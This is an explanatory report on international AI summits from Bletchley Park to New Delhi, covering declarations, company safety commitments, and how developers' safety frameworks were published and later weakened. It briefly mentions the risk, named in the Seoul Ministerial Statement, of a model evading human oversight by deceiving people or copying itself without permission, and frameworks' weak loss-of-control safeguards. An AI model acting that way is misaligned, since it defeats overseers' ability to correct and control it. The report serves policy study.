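# International AI summits: the record, the calls for an emergency summit, and the disclosure standards one might adopt

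## What is an AI summit, and what can it decide?

An AI summit is an international meeting at which heads of government or ministers discuss artificial intelligence (AI), usually with AI companies, researchers and civil society groups attending. The best-known summits form a series that began at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom in November 2023 and continued in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). Switzerland will host another in Geneva in 2027, according to *AI Regulation Globally* (2026), an overview by the law firm RPC. Much of the discussion has concerned frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Few companies build these models, but their effects cross borders, so no government can manage the risks alone.

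In 2026 governments added several meetings at short notice, and the idea of an emergency summit came up. An emergency summit is a meeting of governments outside the normal calendar to deal with a danger they regard as urgent. How much it could achieve depends on who convenes it, what rules it follows, and what kind of text the participants adopt.

### Four kinds of meeting

The AI summit series has no charter, fixed membership or permanent staff, so each host picks the guests and sets the agenda. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, credit this loose structure with part of the early success, because governments put political weight behind events they can shape. But format and results vary from one host to the next. A follow-up by Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) found much the same arrangement still in place: informal governance, host-driven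 agendas and an ad hoc secretariat. Summits also give states a "hook" for announcements, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts it, and a place to align their national rules.

Standing forums meet on a schedule, whether or not anything has happened. The G7 and the G20 have a set membership and a host that changes each year, and AI is one of many items on their agendas. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance deals only with AI. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet again in New York in May 2027. Its strength is the range of countries it brings in. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said 111 of the participating countries had never before joined any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a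 widening US China divide* that China has ambitions to build an alternative institutional structure. Governments that dislike one forum may therefore soon have another to turn to.

Any host willing to send invitations can call a special meeting, and can do so quickly because it needs nobody's consent. On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers, some in Paris and others by video, and the meeting produced a declaration known as the Paris Call. Two weeks later, Barbados and the UN held a summit in Bridgetown, which Nationnews' *Barbados to host international AI safety summit* (2026) had reported on 31 October, little more than three weeks ahead. Guests at such meetings don't have to sign anything. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris discussions, but the United States did not sign the declaration,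 as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

Formal UN sessions have written rules on who can take part and who can vote. The Security Council, which held a meeting on AI on 23 September 2026, can make decisions that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto them. In the General Assembly, every state has one vote and no veto, but a resolution on a subject like AI only recommends action to governments. The Assembly can still create institutions. Its resolution of August 2025 led to both the Global Dialogue and a UN scientific panel on AI, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

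An emergency summit would most likely be a special meeting or a UN session, because the summit series and the standing forums meet on set schedules.

### From a host's summary to a treaty

The texts that summits produce differ considerably in force. A negotiated outcome is a text whose wording governments bargain over and then adopt. A summary that the host writes alone is not a negotiated outcome, nor is a list of pledges that companies or states draw up for themselves. The table lists the outputs from weakest to strongest.

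| Output | Whom it binds | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's summary | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing |
| Call to action | Nobody; the signatories ask for action, often by others | Nobody in particular | Some embarrassment, if the signatories ignore their own request |
| Joint declaration | The signatories, politically but not legally | Journalists, researchers, perhaps the next host | Reputation |
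| Company commitments | The companies that sign, by their own word | Outside groups, using what the companies publish | Reputation, with customers and regulators watching |
| Technical standard | Organisations that adopt it, or that a law or contract obliges to follow it | Auditors, or a regulator where the law requires the standard | A lost certificate or contract; a fine where the law provides one |
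| Treaty | States that have ratified it, once it is in force | The parties, through whatever bodies the treaty creates | A breach of international law, with whatever remedies the treaty provides |

The co-chairs' statement from the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI, 2026) is a typical summary. Ministers from Singapore and South Korea issued it as co-chairs of a council meeting held alongside the New Delhi summit. A chair can finish a text like this the same evening because delegations don't have to approve it, but they don't have to act on it either.

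In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched the "Call for Control", a call to action with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The signatories call on companies to accept mandatory testing before release, on governments to share reports of serious incidents, and on UN members to explore a new international institution. Most of the signatories run governments, so they are partly addressing themselves. But the text sets no deadline and assigns no task to a named body, which makes it hard to show that anyone has failed to comply.

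The Department of Justice Canada defines a declaration as a generally non-binding written instrument that may have political or moral force. The United Nations thesaurus entry *Declarations* similarly describes an act without the binding force of law that nonetheless expresses a "commitment of will". The French presidency published its November text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), while the Dutch government published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Under either title, the text is worded as a declaration. Governments and developers "commit" to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and they agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format. The text names no body to verify compliance and sets no penalty. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks means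 of enforcement. Macron has since argued that access to markets should depend on accepting the Paris principles, allAfrica reported. That would penalise those who stay out, but signatories who broke their promises would still face no penalty unless governments wrote one into law.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or state that no law enforces. At Seoul, sixteen AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising among other things to publish their frameworks for managing severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025. Company commitments rank above declarations in the table because they name a firm, a document to produce and a date, which outsiders can check. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, reports in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that a civil society tracker checked after the deadline and judged that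 six of the sixteen had fallen short. The pledge gave nobody the power to fine them. The ranking is debatable, though, because a company can drop its promise at any time, while a government that has signed a declaration can go on to pass a law.

Technical standards come from specialised bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and a summit can do little more than commission a standard or endorse an existing one. Standards are useful because they are precise. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and an auditor can test a company against them. ISO/IEC 12792 provides a taxonomy of the information that makes an AI system transparent, which matters because two countries can compare their disclosures only if both use the same categories.

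A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. The main example on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. RPC describes it as legally binding, while *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) classed it as non-binding as of March 2026. These descriptions are compatible because a treaty binds only after enough states have ratified it, or formally consented to it after signing. This convention needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026. The EU is not a member state of the Council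 of Europe, so the convention still needs all three member-state ratifications.

Even if the Council of Europe's convention were in force, it would apply to companies only through governments. Article 3 requires each party to address the risks that private actors create but lets it choose how. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply the convention's principles to private actors, and Ukraine has declared that it will take other measures. The explanatory report describes the convention's articles on reporting, oversight and the settlement of disputes, which provide for more follow-up than any summit declaration on AI has had. But after more than two years the convention is still not in force, and a signatory that never ratifies it is bound by almost none of it.

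### Why consensus favours the most reluctant state

Governments normally adopt a summit declaration by consensus, without a vote. The host circulates a draft, delegations object to what they cannot accept, and the host cuts or softens the text until the objections stop. The declaration can therefore be no stronger than the least willing state will sign. If three states would accept wording of strength up to 2, 5 and 9 on a ten-point scale, a text that all three sign can have a strength of 2 at most. Inviting another state can lower this limit but never raise it. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from experience with large international institutions, warning that universal membership could dilute the summits' focus and make agreement harder.

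Two summits in the series resolved this trade-off differently. In Paris in February 2025, around 60 countries signed the closing statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. In New Delhi a year later, 92 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration, including the United States. The American position had hardly softened. "We totally reject global governance of AI," the head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, had said the day before, as eNCA (2026) reported, and India held the text back by a day to collect more signatures. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said in Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure trustworthy robust AI* (2026) that American support for the declaration showed the AI industry approved of its agenda. Governments do change their minds, so the signature alone would not prove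 her point, but together with Kratsios's remark it is fairly persuasive. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) offers a milder but compatible reading, that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal structures.

Weak texts still have some value, because even a modest promise gives the next host something to build on. Dawn (2026) reported that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, called the New Delhi commitments "not completely inconsequential" and thought it most important that there were any.

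The three-state example also assumes that limits stay fixed, but in practice they move. A host can offer a reluctant government something in return, or choose wording vague enough that each side can interpret it differently. Some governments sign because they do not want to be the only one refusing. A host can also give up on unanimity and let willing governments sign, as happened with the Paris Call. Nine governments are on the Dutch list, but the United States and China are not. Their absence is serious because the leading developers of frontier models are in those two countries. Company signatures partly make up for it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed even though the US government did not. Stanciuc notes that Google and Meta did not sign.

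### Three things called disclosure

Politicians who ask for transparency in AI may mean quite different duties. Safety disclosure is what a developer reports about a model's capabilities, tests, safeguards and failures. Developers that signed the Paris Call made this kind of promise when they committed to "disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks". Incident reporting requires a company or government to tell an authority or other states about a serious failure or near miss within a set time. The Paris signatories were more cautious about this, recognising "the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements" without setting a time limit.

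Lobbying means paid or organised attempts to influence the decisions of public officials. Suppose a parliament is drafting a law that would require outside testing of every frontier model before release. An AI company pays a consultancy to meet members of the drafting committee and give them a replacement clause that exempts any model built on one already on sale. Even if the company published excellent safety reports and reported every incident on time, the public would not learn where the exemption came from unless someone published who paid the consultants, whom they met, which clause they wanted and how much they spent. Some countries collect facts of this kind in a lobbying register, an official public list, but the required details differ between countries. A lobbying disclosure standard would be an agreed set of facts that every participating country would require lobbyists or officials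 to publish in the same form.

Neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call mentions lobbying, though both address safety disclosure and incident reporting. An emergency summit could take up all three subjects, but it would have weeks to prepare and perhaps a day or two to negotiate. That is too little time for a treaty and probably for a new technical standard. The summit could realistically produce a declaration, a set of company commitments, or an instruction to experts to draft something firmer.

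## What did the summits from Bletchley to New Delhi agree?

Governments adopted a declaration at each of the first four summits, companies made commitments at Seoul, and the countries at Bletchley Park agreed to support an expert report on the science. The early texts deal mostly with the dangers of frontier models, while the most recent one deals with access to AI and its economic benefits.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

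The British government wanted the first summit to be small and to keep to one subject. Its *AI Safety Summit introduction* said the summit would bring together "a small number of countries", along with academics, companies and civil society groups that had already worked on frontier AI. The summit had five objectives: a shared understanding of the risks, a process for international collaboration, safety measures for individual organisations, joint research, and a demonstration that safe development would let people use AI for good. About 150 representatives attended, according to the *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

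The main result of the Bletchley summit was a two-page text, published by the host as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The European Union and all 28 countries represented, including the United States and China, agreed to it. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The signatories accepted that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentional or not, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop national policies, while recognising that their approaches might differ. They also encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The declaration has no deadlines, though the signatories hoped to meet again in 2024.

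On the second day a smaller group discussed testing. It consisted of ten countries, the EU and the main Western developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. China was not in the group. In the chair's summary, the British government wrote that countries and companies had agreed to "state-led testing" of new models before release. The group's own statement, which the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023), is more cautious. In it, governments "recognise their increasing role" in outside evaluations and plan to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances", so a government that never tested anything could still argue that it had complied.

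Some participants wanted to go much further. Several thought that governments would eventually have to make voluntary commitments law. One suggestion was that governments should presume some models dangerous until developers had proved them safe, and another was that any AI in critical infrastructure should have an infallible off-switch. The British hosts recorded these ideas for future sessions, but none appears in a later summit declaration.

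### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, with most meetings online, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024). They added innovation and inclusivity to an agenda that had covered only safety.

Governments adopted three texts at the Seoul summit, all available in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration, in which they backed the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for developers. They annexed a Statement of Intent on cooperation in AI safety science. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer Ministerial Statement.

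The ministers' text is the most specific that governments have adopted in the series. It describes two severe risks. A model might meaningfully help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify thresholds, meaning levels of risk that would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The statement governments adopted there contains no thresholds.

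China attended in person and joined the ministers' discussions but did not sign. The UK government's announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, gives no reason. Brazil and Ireland, which had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign either, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories.

### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, clause by clause

Nine of the sixteen companies that made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, bringing the total to twenty.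 The Chinese developer DeepSeek is not among them.

The text has eight numbered clauses. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has a full copy under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

| Clause | What the company promises | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess a model's risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | When earlier assessment is appropriate, and how much weight outside evaluations get |
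| II | To set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain them with examples, and monitor how close a model comes | Where the thresholds lie, with input from "trusted actors" |
| III | To explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds, including how it will secure unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | The choice of safeguards |
| IV | To set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy the model at all | The judgement of whether the remaining risk is low enough |
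| V | To keep investing in its ability to carry out clauses I to IV | How much to invest |
| VI | To follow clauses I to V and assign people and resources to the work | How to organise and check this internally |
| VII | To tell the public how it is carrying out clauses I to VI, and to share more detail with trusted actors such as its home government | What to withhold as dangerous or commercially sensitive |
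| VIII | To explain how outsiders take part in assessing its risks, its framework and its compliance | Whether outsiders take part at all |

Suppose a company decides that none of its models should give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. Under clause II it would write this down as a threshold and explain its choice. It would test each new model for the capability under clause I, and under clause III it would describe its safeguards, perhaps filters that block dangerous answers. If the tests showed that users could easily get round the filters and the company had no better safeguard, under clause IV it would have to hold the model back. But the company itself would design the tests and decide whether the filters were good enough. The signatories agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", which rules out the vaguest thresholds, but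 they gave nobody outside the company that job.

Each company promised to publish its safety framework before the Paris summit and to announce and explain any later change in its approach. It also promised to report how it is carrying out the commitments and what part outsiders play.

The companies also agreed to report publicly what their models can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate and inappropriate. This promise comes before the numbered clauses, in a paragraph on "current best practices". The same paragraph covers red-teaming (in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses), incentives for outsiders who report flaws, and ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and video.

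As a disclosure rule, this has several gaps. It sets no common format, so two companies could both comply with documents that can't be compared, and it sets no timetable after the first deadline. Clause VII lets a company keep commercial information private if publication would reveal it "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and the company itself decides whether that is the case. The confidential details go to "trusted actors", and the only governments the text names among them are home governments, meaning those of the countries where the companies have their headquarters. Other countries have no particular claim to see these details, even if millions of their people use a model. No company promised to notify a government of a serious incident.

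### The institutes and the scientific report

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests AI models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom launched what it called the world's first at Bletchley Park, and gave it the immediate task of having evaluations ready for the next generation of models. Companies at the summit agreed to work with the institute so that it could test their models before deployment, and to work with other countries' institutes, including that of the United States.

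At Seoul, the ten leaders and the EU stated a "shared ambition to develop an international network" of these institutes. The ministers planned for the institutes to share evaluation datasets and write testing guidelines together. By early 2025 the network existed and the United States chaired it, according to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British security think tank RUSI. He adds that China had set up its own AI Safety Association, with testing centres in Beijing and Shanghai.

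The International AI Safety Report also began at Bletchley Park, under the working title "State of the Science". The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair the writing group, and the participating countries were to have representatives on an advisory panel. The report was meant to give governments a common account of what frontier models can do and how they might cause harm. The group published an interim version before the Seoul summit and the full version shortly before the Paris summit.

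The institutes and the report may matter more than the declarations. An institute with its own staff and budget can keep testing models whoever hosts the next summit, even if that host drops a subject from the agenda.

### Paris, February 2025

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and co-hosted it with India on 10 and 11 February 2025. Participants from more than 100 countries attended. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* lists three objectives: to give more people access to safe and reliable AI, to make AI less harmful to the environment, and to make global governance effective and inclusive. Safety came mainly under "Trust in AI", one of five themes.

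The main text was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. Sources differ on how many signed it. The copy on the Prime Minister of Canada's website lists 60 signatories: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64. The version in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) has 73 entries, but it includes companies and campaign groups and lists Estonia twice. The Canadian list is the most useful for comparing governments.

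The signatories set out six priorities, including narrower digital divides, a competitive AI industry and good jobs. They announced a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, which nine countries founded to support openly shared data, models and tools, and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, to be run with the International Energy Agency. The UN Environment Programme announced that it had separately launched a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI with France and the ITU. The signatories also reaffirmed their commitment to start the UN Global Dialogue on AI governance. On safety, they praised the first two summits and took note of the voluntary commitments that companies had made there.

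A British minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), explained the United Kingdom's refusal to sign in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. She wrote that the government agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on the harder questions around national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). The government's stated reason is at least consistent with the declaration, which never mentions national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington.

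The US government declined to give reasons for its own refusal, the Law Gazette reported. Vice President JD Vance came close to giving one when he told the other leaders in his speech that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety" (transcript in The Spectator, *Read: JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*). Ó hÉigeartaigh mentions wide speculation that the Americans objected to language on diversity and inclusion, and cites a Times report that Washington had demanded a text with no reference to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The final statement doesn't mention existential risk but does refer to the UN and to AI's energy use, so if the Times was right, it met one of the three American demands.

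Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the Canadian list. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that "multiple other countries" from the Bletchley process refused to sign, but does not name them or give their reasons.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India called the fourth meeting the AI Impact Summit and made access to AI its main aim. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters all participants had accepted the principle of "democratising" AI resources so that they reach everyone in society. The New Delhi Declaration has seven "chakras", or pillars, covering access to AI resources, economic growth, secure and trusted AI, science, social empowerment, skills and energy efficiency.

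*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by India's embassy in Belgrade, lists 89 endorsers: 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The Week reported 88, and the count rose to 91 after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. The United Kingdom and the United States both endorsed this text, as did China, Russia and Iran.

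The declaration's wording helps explain how the governments could all agree. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The governments mostly "recognize" or "take note of" projects, such as a charter on spreading access to AI and a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices. In diplomatic language, taking note of a project means neither approving nor rejecting it. A government could therefore endorse the declaration without changing any policy, which probably made it easier for the Americans to sign.

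Companies also made new promises, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which had little in common with the Seoul commitments. Under one of the New Delhi commitments, frontier developers and Indian companies will work together to produce evidence on how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

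### Was safety pushed aside?

Ó hÉigeartaigh makes this charge most strongly, writing that discussions of risk in Paris were "not so much deprioritised as excised". Participating organisations had to arrange their own sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and the new International AI Safety Report was given a back room. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the change more neutrally as a move from an exclusive focus on safety to a focus on adopting AI.

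Word counts from the four main declarations support the charge. The counts below include compounds such as "risk-based" and names such as "AI Safety Summit". The signatory totals exclude the EU and other organisations.

| Text | Countries | "Safety" | "Risk" | Most serious danger described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 | 12 | 18 | Catastrophic harm from frontier models |
| Seoul Declaration | 10 | 8 | 4 | None in detail; the separate Ministerial Statement covers weapons and loss of oversight |
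| Paris statement | 58 | 4 | 1 | Risks to the integrity of information |
| New Delhi Declaration | 87 | 0 | 0 | None; the text mentions "potential security aspects" |

Word counts are a crude measure, because the later texts are shorter than the Bletchley Declaration and use "security" in some places where earlier texts used "safety". The British government made the same change, with Twycross writing of "AI security" and never of AI safety. But the change in vocabulary doesn't explain the last column. In 2023 and 2024 governments described particular ways in which a frontier model might do enormous damage. By 2026 they described none, and the New Delhi text does not mention frontier models.

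The hosts defended the change in emphasis. Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for AI, said when discussing the new name that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so to hold people back (Washington AI Network Podcast, 2024, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action*). In New Delhi she argued that holding the summit in a country of the Global South showed AI to be a worldwide transformation and not the privilege of a few nations or companies (Digital Watch, *Building Trusted AI at Scale*, 2026). António Guterres expressed a similar concern in a speech that the United Nations published, saying that while some companies and countries race ahead, "most developing nations find themselves left out in the cold". The development platform eTrade for all called the Paris summit a success because it ended Bletchley's concentration on AI risk.

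Participation did widen, as the hosts say. Three African countries agreed to the Bletchley Declaration and twelve endorsed the New Delhi one, along with small island states such as Fiji, the Maldives and the Seychelles. For many of these governments, affordable computing power and trained staff are more pressing than the behaviour of unreleased models from companies in California. A summit that never discussed their needs would have had little claim to represent the world.

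But this is a reason to add subjects, not to drop the old ones. India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all accepted the warning of catastrophic harm in 2023, in a declaration that also promised help for developing countries. The Seoul texts, too, covered both safety and inclusion. Two other explanations seem more likely. The new American government had a different position on safety, and France had investment to promote. Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI at the time of the summit. Neither fact proves what the negotiators intended, but both fit the timing better than a new concern for development.

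The charge holds for the declarations, but it is weaker for the work itself, because the institutes kept testing models and the scientific report came out on schedule. Ó hÉigeartaigh did not want India to restore the Bletchley agenda, because he thought a summit on everything would produce watered-down texts and safety would do better in separate, more focused talks with American support. His reasoning also supports a special meeting on frontier risk, as long as the governments that matter agree to come.

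### Lobbying, and the next summit

None of the four declarations mentions lobbying or corporate influence on governments, and neither do the Seoul Ministerial Statement and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The Paris signatories came nearest when they made "avoiding market concentration" a priority. That priority concerns competition, though a company with few rivals may well have more political influence. The early texts call for transparency about developers' models, and Clause VIII of the company commitments covers outsiders' role in a company's risk assessments, but no provision covers what companies contribute to laws. In New Delhi, governments recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" but did not address how much influence industry had over the rules.

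The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that the Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced the dates in July 2026 and said that Switzerland wanted to give attention to the participation of developing countries. La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reported in August that the motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and that reliable and responsible AI is one of two priorities. Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will be in charge of carrying out the plans, with a budget of nearly six million francs. The Swiss government also said that sponsors and other donors must have no influence. This rule covers only one event, but it addresses corporate influence more directly than any summit declaration so far.

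## Were the promises made at the summits kept?

Most companies that promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework have done so. But the frameworks leave the hardest decisions to the companies' judgement, and several companies have since weakened theirs. Governments followed through on research and further meetings, but not on their plan to define which risks from frontier models would be intolerable.

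### The promise to publish a safety framework

The companies that signed at Seoul had until the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. A month later, twelve companies had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, gives the position of all twenty signatories.

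| What the company published | Original signatories (16) | Later signatories (4) |
|---|---|---|
| A framework for severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Something related | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) | None |
| Nothing | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | 01.ai, MiniMax |

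By the simplest test, ten of the original sixteen companies kept their promise. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, applied a stricter test. The group said in a press release, reposted by Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), that most of the sixteen, including Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. xAI had published only a draft by the deadline.

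None of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) rightly adds that the problem is not specific to Chinese companies. The other signatories that haven't published one are American, French and Emirati. The number of companies with published frameworks was still twelve in September 2026, when Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every published version.

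*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) already had frameworks before Seoul and that the commitments drew on them. The dates suggest that the promise prompted other companies to adopt frameworks. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that at least twelve companies had frameworks and that over half had announced them in 2025. METR had already counted twelve by March. If these are the same twelve, more than half of the frameworks appeared within a few weeks of the deadline, which would be unlikely if the deadline had no effect.

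### What the frameworks leave out

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared all twelve frameworks with risk management in older dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored them on 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. A framework got 0% on a criterion it never mentioned, 50% for a moderately detailed treatment with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Tentative wording such as "we may" scored lower than commitments such as "we will".

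Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest, with 8%, and the median was 18%. The authors work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped write the framework of G42, which finished third with 24%. They call their benchmark aspirational, and a young industry was bound to score badly when measured against nuclear power. But a company that matched its best competitor on each criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall reflects what companies chose to adopt.

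Several omissions relate directly to what the companies promised in Seoul. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They typically used words such as "severe" and "acceptable", which no outsider could test. The companies also promised to explain how outsiders take part in assessing their models. None committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference. No company described a real process for finding dangers it had not already listed.

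Safeguards against loss of control, meaning a model that acts against its developer's wishes, were the weakest part of risk treatment, with a median of 6%. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do. That may accurately reflect the state of the science, but a government cannot use it to judge how well prepared a company is. Most frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" about pausing development, and senior management usually makes the final decision.

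Stelling and colleagues assessed documents, so a company's score reflects how thorough its framework is rather than how carefully the company behaves. They do give one example of a company's behaviour differing from its framework. xAI released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the standard report on a model's properties and tests, although xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results. On cybersecurity tests, Grok 4 exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds.

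### How companies rewrote their frameworks

A framework can also change after publication. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards. Frequent revision can be reasonable, because models and testing methods change quickly, but at Seoul the companies promised to announce and explain changes of approach. Zhu's study is close to a direct test of that promise.

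Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a threshold, the strength of an obligation or the consequence of a test result. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies also added 173 commitments. If these additions are included, those 230 changes make up just under half of all material changes.

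The companies' accounts of these changes were incomplete. Eight revisions came with some explanation, but a reader could not have identified 64% of the material changes in them from the explanation alone. If a vague mention of the general topic counts as identifying a change, the figure falls to 30%. Companies were more open about strengthening commitments than about weakening them. Readers could not have identified 52% of the strengthened commitments, compared with 70% of the weakened ones. xAI did not explain any of its four revisions, which is hard to reconcile with what it signed.

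Google DeepMind, for example, changed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Version 2.0 of its framework referred to a substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", over the rates of 2020–2024. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates" and gives no number. The company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Zhu coded the changes with help from Claude models, which are made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study. No second person coded them independently. When other models repeated part of the coding, the totals changed by only a few points, though the results often differed on whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. The direction of the findings is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

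The most important retreat is from the promise not to develop or deploy a model if the company cannot keep its risks within the company's thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A serious argument for this is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But the Seoul text contains no exception for competitors, and Stelling and colleagues note the danger that each company will lower its standards to match the others. Anthropic explained its decision publicly and at length, which satisfies the promise to explain changes but doesn't restore the pause.

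### Scores for wider conduct

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on eight pledges made to the US government from July 2023 onwards. These pledges were separate from the summit promises but cover similar ground, including red-teaming, security and public reporting. The researchers split the White House pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a point wherever a company's own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed it had kept its promise. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

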